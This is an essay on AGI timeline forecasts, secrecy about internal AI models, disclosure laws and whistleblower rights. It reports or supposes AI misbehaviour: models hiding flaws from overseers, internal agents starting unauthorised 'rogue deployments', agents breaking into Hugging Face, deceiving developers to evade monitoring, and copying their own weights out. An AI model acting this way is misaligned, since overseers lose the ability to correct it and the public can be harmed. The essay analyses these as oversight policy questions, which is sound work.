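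This is close to what an advocate of silence would have predicted, but there is little evidence that the essay caused it. Aschenbrenner had forecast a government project, and the commission asked for one soon afterwards. However, the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common (Altman had used it in his 2015 email to Musk), and the commission's job is to look for risks from China. The essay may have made the idea easier to propose. Congress set up no such programme in the following year. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its aim was to use AI in scientific research.

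There is better evidence that "AI 2027" reached a powerful reader. In May 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that AI worried him and that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which might leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

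Vance had evidently noticed the danger but still reasoned about it as a race. The scenario can't have done much to cause this, because he had told a summit in Paris that February, two months before it came out, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario may have given him another worry without changing his policy.

Members of Congress soon began to talk in the same terms. Beall (2025) told a House committee on China in June that America was in two races, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the lawmakers' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values, and said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it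 was known to be safe. The forecasts were probably one influence among several. Representative Jill Tokuda cited Beall's testimony when she asked about existential threats, and members could also see how quickly chatbots were improving.

### Investors

Some people in the safety community thought forecasts like these were a mistake. In an online discussion, one objected that an investor who learns that AGI is near but doesn't learn to fear it will rush to fund the race. Another recalled that people who weren't close to MIRI's circle were once often discouraged from organising large AI safety events, because the message was so easy to get wrong.

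A researcher whose paper had provoked similar worries replied that he had the same worries before publication but had not seen them come true. In his experience, very few people sincerely believed in short timelines without being frightened. Venture capitalists mostly took the message to mean that AI companies' revenue would grow a hundredfold within five years. They then wanted to fund small companies building products on existing models, since most venture funds are too small to invest in the leading laboratories. He had noticed no jump in the share price of the chip maker Nvidia when his paper came out. He admitted that the people who contacted him were probably not typical.

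Aschenbrenner's fund shows that at least some investors saw an opportunity. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47 per cent after fees in the first half of the year. Buying existing shares does not give money to the companies, although higher share prices make it easier for them to raise more. The fund was also small compared with what the industry was already planning to spend. His essay opens with executives moving from plans for $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones, so by his own account they had made these plans before he wrote it.

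He also stood to profit from the belief he was promoting, which is the incentive Taylor had warned about, although his fund's returns suggest that markets did underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, as a member of the project's team.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

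The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a conditional ban, the opposite of a Manhattan Project. Roussel and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and eventually more than 100,000 others also signed. Nobody could have organised such a campaign while keeping quiet about whether superintelligence was possible.

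The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for this result, and people often support safety in a poll without caring enough to vote on it. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the figure, but that poll dates from 2023 and its respondents were answering a different question. Sixty-one per cent of them said that AI threatened humanity's future.

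Critics answered that a ban would hand the technology to China. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Wu made the announcement in September 2025, a month before the statement and not shortly after it, as they report, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The announcement does show that a leading Chinese company already took superintelligence seriously enough to put it in a public plan.

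Polls can't show whether hearing a forecast changed people's minds. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to read that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no forecast. The shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to come or how much they supported retraining programmes and a universal basic income.

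Little experimental evidence therefore supports the claim that citizens will demand action once they learn that AGI is near. However, a few sentences from a researcher are a weak treatment, and some participants probably did not believe that transformative AI was two years away. The experiment's questions were also about jobs, not a ban or the loss of human control.

Messages about danger seem to have more effect. In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about the immediate harms throughout. Several participants in the online discussion had reached a similar view without the data. They wanted to spend less effort persuading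 people that AGI was imminent and more explaining how dangerous it was and what anyone could do about it.

### Autumn 2026

On September 16, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A week later, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, while technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

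Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee on September 30 that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate their own research. He guessed that they had about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He had resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could say such things freely.

The administration was less consistent. On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the laboratories had to take responsibility for the risks they created, and that America would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In early October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". He told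 Reuters in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as America stayed ahead of China. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on November 30 that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction, and he called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight and the disclosure of risks. China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese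 outlet.

These responses use the vocabulary of the forecasts, including superintelligence, AI that improves itself and the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo helped popularise those ideas, but the ideas had been in print for decades, and by the autumn governments had more immediate reasons to act. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kokotajlo used the attack in his testimony to help senators picture what he was predicting.

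Voters also had more immediate concerns. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates in the November midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. At a House roundtable in April, described in the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members discussed existential fears, but they also raised federal data, fake pornography and whether an AI might refuse military orders on moral grounds. If the forecasts mattered, it was probably because they gave officials a ready explanation when something alarming happened.

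The race has continued throughout, but the *Qiushi* essay and Bessent's proposal are hard to reconcile with the simple prediction that governments will only race faster once they believe superintelligence is feasible. In the race model that separates feasibility from danger, believing superintelligence is feasible leads states to race, while believing it is dangerous leads them to hold back. By late 2026, officials in all three countries had heard both claims.

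### The cost of naming a year

Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" was a mistake. In the 2025 argument about Open Philanthropy, he wrote that "pretending to be a prophet" would damage credibility once 2027 came, and that the title gained short-term attention to the detriment of more cooperative people. He had not complained earlier because he did not expect complaining to make a difference.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. This author had argued for a time for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and an objection from Yudkowsky would have strengthened his case. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have been wrong to keep quiet. Kokotajlo had been drawn to "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like". The web address proposed for the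 undated title also contained "2027".

Other participants defended the choice. One said that people who believe in short timelines should say so loudly, so that others can act in time and correct them if they turn out to be wrong. Another thought the exact year hardly mattered, because nobody would criticize the title if AI no longer looked like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have prevented criticism if it still did.

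The scenario's title caused confusion. When Kokotajlo's group published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with medians from the new one, and had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. In November 2025, the group added a note to the scenario saying that it did not know when AGI would arrive. A commenter urged the group to rename the scenario because many people would remember only its title, but one author thought the drawbacks would be very large for a change that only repeated what they had said from the start.

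When a forecaster names a date and misses it, later forecasters find it harder to get a hearing. But nobody can use a forecast without a date to plan. Kokotajlo's group took a reasonable middle course by publishing probabilities, revising them about once a quarter and grading its own errors, although few of the people who remember the title "AI 2027" will read the updates.

### When company leaders make the forecasts

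By late 2026 the people building AGI were publicly predicting when it would arrive. The *Free Press Journal* reported in October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is easier than matching skilled humans. Anthropic had forecast powerful AI even sooner, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6 per cent. It gave the company some credit for committing to a prediction, but said a more precise definition would have been better.

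In 2011, a year after helping to found DeepMind, Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AGI around 2028. The post was public, but almost nobody acted on it. His forecast has barely changed in the fifteen years since, but his company now has products that people can try for themselves. This suggests that silence about timelines in the 2010s protected less than its advocates thought, because a prediction alone persuaded few people who were not already interested.

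Leading developers have mostly made public whether they think they can build AGI, and roughly when. Their forecasts are still hard to check, because executives have products to sell and money to raise, and each defines AGI differently. The companies hold the best evidence about timing, including how capable their unreleased models are and how much those models speed up research. Kokotajlo's group had to estimate this speedup, or uplift, partly from surveys that Anthropic had chosen to publish, in which Anthropic's own staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Under the simple method in the August update, changing the uplift from 1.04 to 2 moves the forecast date for the automated coder by about two years. Voters could use a reliable uplift figure to judge how much time they have to prepare, but a competitor could also use it to judge how far behind it is.

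## The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo used to believe that openness about building AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to produce an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power from everyone else. He had changed his mind by April 2025, when he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* soon after *AI 2027*. The essay had been in draft for a year. It is mostly about what a company should tell outsiders once it has AGI or is close to it. In it, as in his group's forecasts, AGI means a system that matches the best humans.

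### How a few months of secrecy could concentrate power

Companies have new capabilities for some time before they tell the public. Kokotajlo guessed that the gap was typically three to nine months and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to widen it. They would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash and spur competitors to race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down, much as the leaders of the Manhattan Project had worried about Congress.

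A company that built AGI in secret might find this secret easier to keep than earlier ones. Kokotajlo mentions Dragonfly and Maven, two secret Google projects that became public in 2018 after employees objected to them. If the AGI did much of the research, the company would need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could leak. Meanwhile the company would be using the AGI to build better systems, and the public would fall further behind each month. Kokotajlo acknowledges that secrecy could be impossible, for instance if the only way to train AGI was to let it learn from millions of customers.

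During those months a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and some officials close to the president would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Kokotajlo lists some of the questions they would face. Should the AI always obey its official instructions, or should it expose its makers if they seem corrupt? Whose side should it take if the company and the government fall out? Is it worth redesigning the system so that people can read its thoughts, if that would take time and money and make it weaker? Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations until they were satisfied that it would not. Kokotajlo expects people on an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

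He also explains why the White House would probably be involved. Even executives who were plotting to seize power would want to tell the president about the project, because otherwise a whistleblower might alarm him into closing it. If they had already asked him to help protect it from China, he would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would not want to consult many outside experts either, since each of them might leak.

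Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that this group would believe its AI was safe and be wrong. People can fix most flaws in an AI's goals once they notice them, but a flaw might lead the AI to stop them from noticing. If such an AI were more capable than its overseers and had access to the company's systems, a single flaw of this kind could be catastrophic. This is the most speculative step in the argument. In a footnote he gives rough odds for the ways an AI's goals could go wrong, but some of the odds refer to categories missing from his list, and the odds add up to only 95 per cent.

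The argument about power applies even if the AI does exactly what the group wants, because the group could ask it to help take over the American government. Kokotajlo hopes the group would hand power back, but he can see why decent people might not. Executives who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and they could ask the AI how to avoid one.

One reader objected that openness would not prevent this, because whoever chose the AI's goals would hold the power, and nobody has a working method for letting all of humanity choose them. Kokotajlo partly agrees, since he expects the same small group to make the decisions even under the rules he proposes. But publicity would let other people object before those decisions became irreversible, which seems worth having even if it falls well short of democratic control.

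### Measuring the gap

When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, outsiders could only guess how far companies' internal models were ahead of their public ones. But between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also see the raw text in which the models reason through a problem.

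METR often measures capability by a "time horizon". A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of 12 hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. An 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for that period:

| | Best public models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | Probably 16 hours or more |
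| 80% horizon | About 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

The gap in months depends on how fast the horizons are growing. If they double every four months, for example, the difference at 50 per cent amounts to at least a month and a half, and the difference at 80 per cent to four to six months. Neither figure is precise, because the ranges are so wide.

A more direct comparison suggests a short gap. By May 19, when the report came out, METR found that none of the internal models it had tested were significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists under April, had horizons of about 17.4 and 3.1 hours, close to METR's estimates for the internal models. The public record therefore took two or three months to catch up, which is at or just below the low end of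 Kokotajlo's range.

But a company can document a model without letting everyone use it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for many months. The public still knew what the model could do. Kokotajlo objects to companies delaying the announcement, but he does not object to their holding back the model.

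The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill. The companies told METR that they had shared their best models, and they could withdraw without anyone outside the pilot knowing until they approved the release of their information. METR admitted that it had sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A company with an unusually long lead would have had the most reason to withdraw, so a voluntary exercise like this is more likely to understate the gap than to exaggerate it.

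A gap of a few months will also matter more if AI makes research faster. If AI doubles the pace, three months of secrecy hide as much progress as six months used to.

### Why he stopped favouring secrecy

Kokotajlo used to fear that announcing a milestone would make rivals hurry. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. That would have been a poor description of 2022, when ChatGPT pushed Google to move much faster. By 2025 the leading companies were spending so heavily that his view was much more plausible.

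Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools this would require. If the companies did agree to slow down, news of a rival's breakthrough could make them speed up again. But they would also need to know whether their rivals were keeping to the agreement.

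Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress undermines restraint supports Kokotajlo's conclusion. But they assume that a hidden capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it, while Kokotajlo worries most about what an AI might do inside the company before outsiders know it exists. In the spring of 2026, METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be very hard to stop.

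Kokotajlo's next reason is that he expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a strong argument against hiding a project's existence from citizens to keep it from a foreign power. It is a weaker argument against hiding the details, because a spy who learns that a system exists may still fail to steal it.

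He also decided that he had thought about openness too simply. He had argued against companies publishing their code and weights without considering the options between that and letting only a few insiders know what they had built. He had also underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had once thought the best protection was for good people to get AGI first, but he came to believe the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt even them.

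### What the public would see

Under Kokotajlo's compromise, the public would know what the latest systems could do and could criticise the people making the hard decisions. Outside scientists could study the models and the company's "safety case", a written argument that the system is safe enough. Terrorists would not get the weights. He suggests several particular rules, but is less confident about them than about the general position.

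Chief executives would begin by publicly promising not to train AGI in secret. They would say that doing so might not be possible, but that if it was, it would be unsafe and unethical. Such a promise is easy to make and hard to enforce, but it might help an employee who found that the company was breaking it.

Once a company's AI reached an agreed score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability and keep the list up to date. People would then learn about a new ability when it existed, rather than when it became a product. The list would not explain how the company achieved the results.

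The boldest proposal is to let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model the company still uses internally. They would look for flaws and do alignment research through a monitored connection, so the weights would stay on the company's computers. One reader worried about misuse, since companies had been unwilling to share models without safeguards even with academics. After another participant defended the idea, the reader agreed that monitoring could work well if each researcher's use were limited and people audited about one transcript in a thousand.

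The company would also publish its safety case, revise it as things changed and invite public comment. Employees could criticise it on social media without asking permission. Kokotajlo wants companies to adopt these commitments voluntarily and governments to write reporting requirements into law.

He expects the measures to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into finding faults in the safety case. This is probably the best practical argument for them, though the number is a guess. Ten thousand researchers would not help much with a flaw that nobody knows how to detect, but they would be less likely than a few dozen employees to share blind spots or to depend on the company for their salaries.

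METR had already argued for a more modest kind of openness in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asked companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build more powerful systems and for disclosing dangerous capabilities, rather than everything about their unreleased models. It granted that transparency sometimes reduces security. METR has also proposed giving different audiences different amounts of information, so that a government, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary might see things the public does not. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* notes that a company obliged to report the dangers it finds has a reason not to look for them. Kokotajlo does not discuss this drawback.

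### What competitors would see

The main objection to these disclosures is that they would help competitors. A reader of the essay argued that internal test results, access to models and candid employees would together show rivals which lines of research were working. Rivals could also use the results to raise money, and could train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation.

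Kokotajlo replies that people, especially company leaders and officials, exaggerate this drawback. The Chinese government will probably find out what is happening anyway, by spying and hacking. Much of what it might learn from the disclosures, such as the reasoning in a safety case, would not help it race faster.

This answers the objection only for foreign governments. As the reader pointed out, American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn a lot from a public leaderboard. Another participant gave a better answer by considering a rule that applied to every company. A developer that disclosed alone would help its competitors without getting anything in return. If every developer had to disclose, the important question would be whether a closer race between American companies did more harm than an informed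 public did good. This participant thought that investors and people in the industry mostly knew what was going on already, but that the public found it harder to respond because anyone could dismiss the news as hype until a credible source confirmed it.

Anthropic raised the same objection in practice in the autumn of 2026, when it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a missing item mattered to those conclusions, but it could not always describe what was missing.

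METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could read both judgements but not most of the evidence for them.

The redactions also gave readers a false sense of certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and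 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

A competitor would probably not benefit much from learning that the speedup figure was about two instead of somewhat less. Citizens would have had a more accurate idea of how quickly the technology was moving and how unsure its makers were. Companies can reasonably hide the techniques that produce the speedup, and some of the redacted evidence may have revealed them, but the estimate and its uncertainty are the kind of information Kokotajlo wants the public to have.

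### A trial with encryption

The encryption episode of late 2026 was an example of partial disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that weaknesses existed but kept the methods secret. In their joint statement of December 5, they added that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop those models from helping people develop new attacks. This resembles Kokotajlo's compromise, except that the companies kept attack methods secret rather than weights.

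Until that week, events looked more like the secret project he had warned about. The companies found the flaws while testing unreleased models, and their private talks with the administration began perhaps three to six months before the public warning of December 2. Outsiders can't calculate the delay properly without knowing when the flaws were found. A few executives and officials decided what everyone else would hear and when. VandeHei also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models under the same unannounced arrangement.

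Secrecy about AI capabilities can evidently last for months, even when at least three companies and the government know. But the leaders did not all behave as Kokotajlo predicted. The two companies said they reported the flaws promptly and urged the government to act responsibly and quickly. The NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and they welcomed the instructions that followed.

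When the warning came, it gave people too little information to judge how worried to be. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, it and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible if the danger is serious but not imminent, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Rumours had already spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. According to Caputo and colleagues, cryptocurrencies plunged, shares in security companies soared, and an American official told people they did not have to hoard food.

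The companies' statement on December 5 eased some of the alarm but still named no algorithm. The Rupture Brief points out, for example, that the companies did not say whether the flaws affected Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Naming the affected systems would have helped their owners, but it would also have told attackers where to start. Kokotajlo's answer would be to let many outside experts study the evidence under supervision, but the companies announced no such arrangement.

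The government's request for a pause in the research was also secret, and the public learned of it from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted the two companies to leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request at the time, the joint statement did not mention it, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

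Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop their adversaries. But she said companies should take care in disclosing flaws that threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess them and respond. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers have long held that surviving attacks is a reason to trust a system. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article the next day.

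Her argument is hard to apply to AGI. Research that finds a flaw in a cipher also helps people replace the cipher, so stopping it hurts the defenders. Building a more capable AI doesn't make that AI safer in the same way. She is right that a secret pause by two companies cannot bind anyone else, but for AGI that is a reason to seek an agreement that others can verify, not necessarily to continue at full speed.

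Encryption was also an unusually easy case for partial disclosure because a fix was available. The American standards agency had published its first replacements, which rely on different mathematics, in 2024. The months of silence still did some harm, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once he can break the encryption. Nobody has a tested fix for AGI. If the public learned that it exists, people would have to decide whether to let the company continue, and they would need to see much more of the evidence to decide that than to update a computer.

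A claim to have broken a cipher is also easier to check than a claim that an AGI is safe. If a company showed its attack to a few trusted cryptographers, they could test it and report whether it worked. A safety case for AGI would rest on disputed judgements about how a new kind of system might behave, so a small panel's approval would settle less.

It is too early to tell whether the announcement helped anyone attack encryption. A rival that had doubted whether AI could find flaws in encryption has now heard from two leading companies that it can. If that rival finds the same flaws next year, nobody will know whether it would have looked for them without the announcement.

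## What employees may say and what companies must publish

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves, in talks with the government, how much to tell the public about the encryption flaws. Legislators and employees have tried to give companies less choice about what to disclose. To see how far they have succeeded, suppose a company concluded tomorrow that it had AGI, or would have it within months. Whom would it have to tell, and when? If it told nobody, could an employee speak up?

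### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a great deal of money by criticising it. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that departing employees were asked to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one departing employee, Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

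The agreement was more misleading than an ordinary duty of confidentiality because those who signed it were forbidden to mention it. A reporter who asked ten former employees about safety at OpenAI and heard no complaints could not have known whether they were satisfied or had signed the agreement. Dennis Thompson would let officials keep a secret if they admit they are keeping one, but these employees had promised not to admit it.

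Within days, Altman said that the company had never enforced the equity clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In a message reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism. One participant in a later online discussion doubted that many former employees had been released, because few had reported it. Piper replied that she was quite confident they had.

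### The right to warn

Former employees could now criticise OpenAI, but they still could not reveal confidential information. On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about this. Six of them signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to make four commitments:

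- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

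The signatories accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous channel if their company had one. Until it did, they wanted staff to remain free to take those concerns to the public.

Under these commitments, an employee who thought her company had AGI and was not ready for it could tell the board or a regulator at once. Whether she could eventually tell the public would depend on what counts as a trade secret. Saunders, one of the signatories, defines the term narrowly in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He considers internal discussions confidential, but not trade secrets unless they contain such information. By this definition, the fact that a company has AGI is not a trade secret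 either, because nobody can copy a system just from knowing that it exists. A company's lawyers would probably prefer a broader definition.

### Three sets of rules

The signatories complained that companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Since then, California and New York have passed disclosure laws, and the European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models have started to apply.

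California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

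The EU's AI Act sets out general duties, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Companies can follow the code or find another way to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company complies if it follows the code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates when the rules take effect and when the Commission's powers to enforce them begin.

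| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Only indirectly, in reports about released models |
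| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What regulators would learn

These rules require a company to report when it releases a model, when something goes badly wrong, or when a scheduled risk report is due, but none requires it to report that it has AGI.

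In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A company that sent its last summary on December 1 and decided on December 6 that it had AGI would not have to send another until around March 1. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An expert might guess from the summary's description of these dangers that the company had AGI, but the company would not have to say so.

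The office must also restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The California Legislature expressly allowed officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor, state legislators and the federal government, but left the internal-use summaries out of that provision. New York's office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies.

An incident could make the news come out sooner. The company would have to report it if the AGI deceived its developers to evade their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Losing control of the model is reportable in its own right only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a similar attack would probably be reportable only if it involved this kind of deception. In Europe,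 a company that follows the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Commission issued a form for such reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The European code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their timelines. Each company defines levels of risk for its models and must estimate when they will reach the next level. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it has to justify the estimate and explain its assumptions. It must send all of this to the AI Office without redactions. When a company releases a model, it must also describe broadly how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in their abilities.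 It generally has to update the report on its most capable released models at least every six months.

A company that expected AGI by the spring would therefore have to give the AI Office some sign of this, though perhaps not immediately. If it last reported in October, its next report might not be due until April. It would have to send an update sooner if it had reason to think its case for the released model's safety no longer held. The company would have to submit a full report on the AGI itself only when it put the AGI on the European market. An American company that used its AGI only for research in California might never have to submit one.

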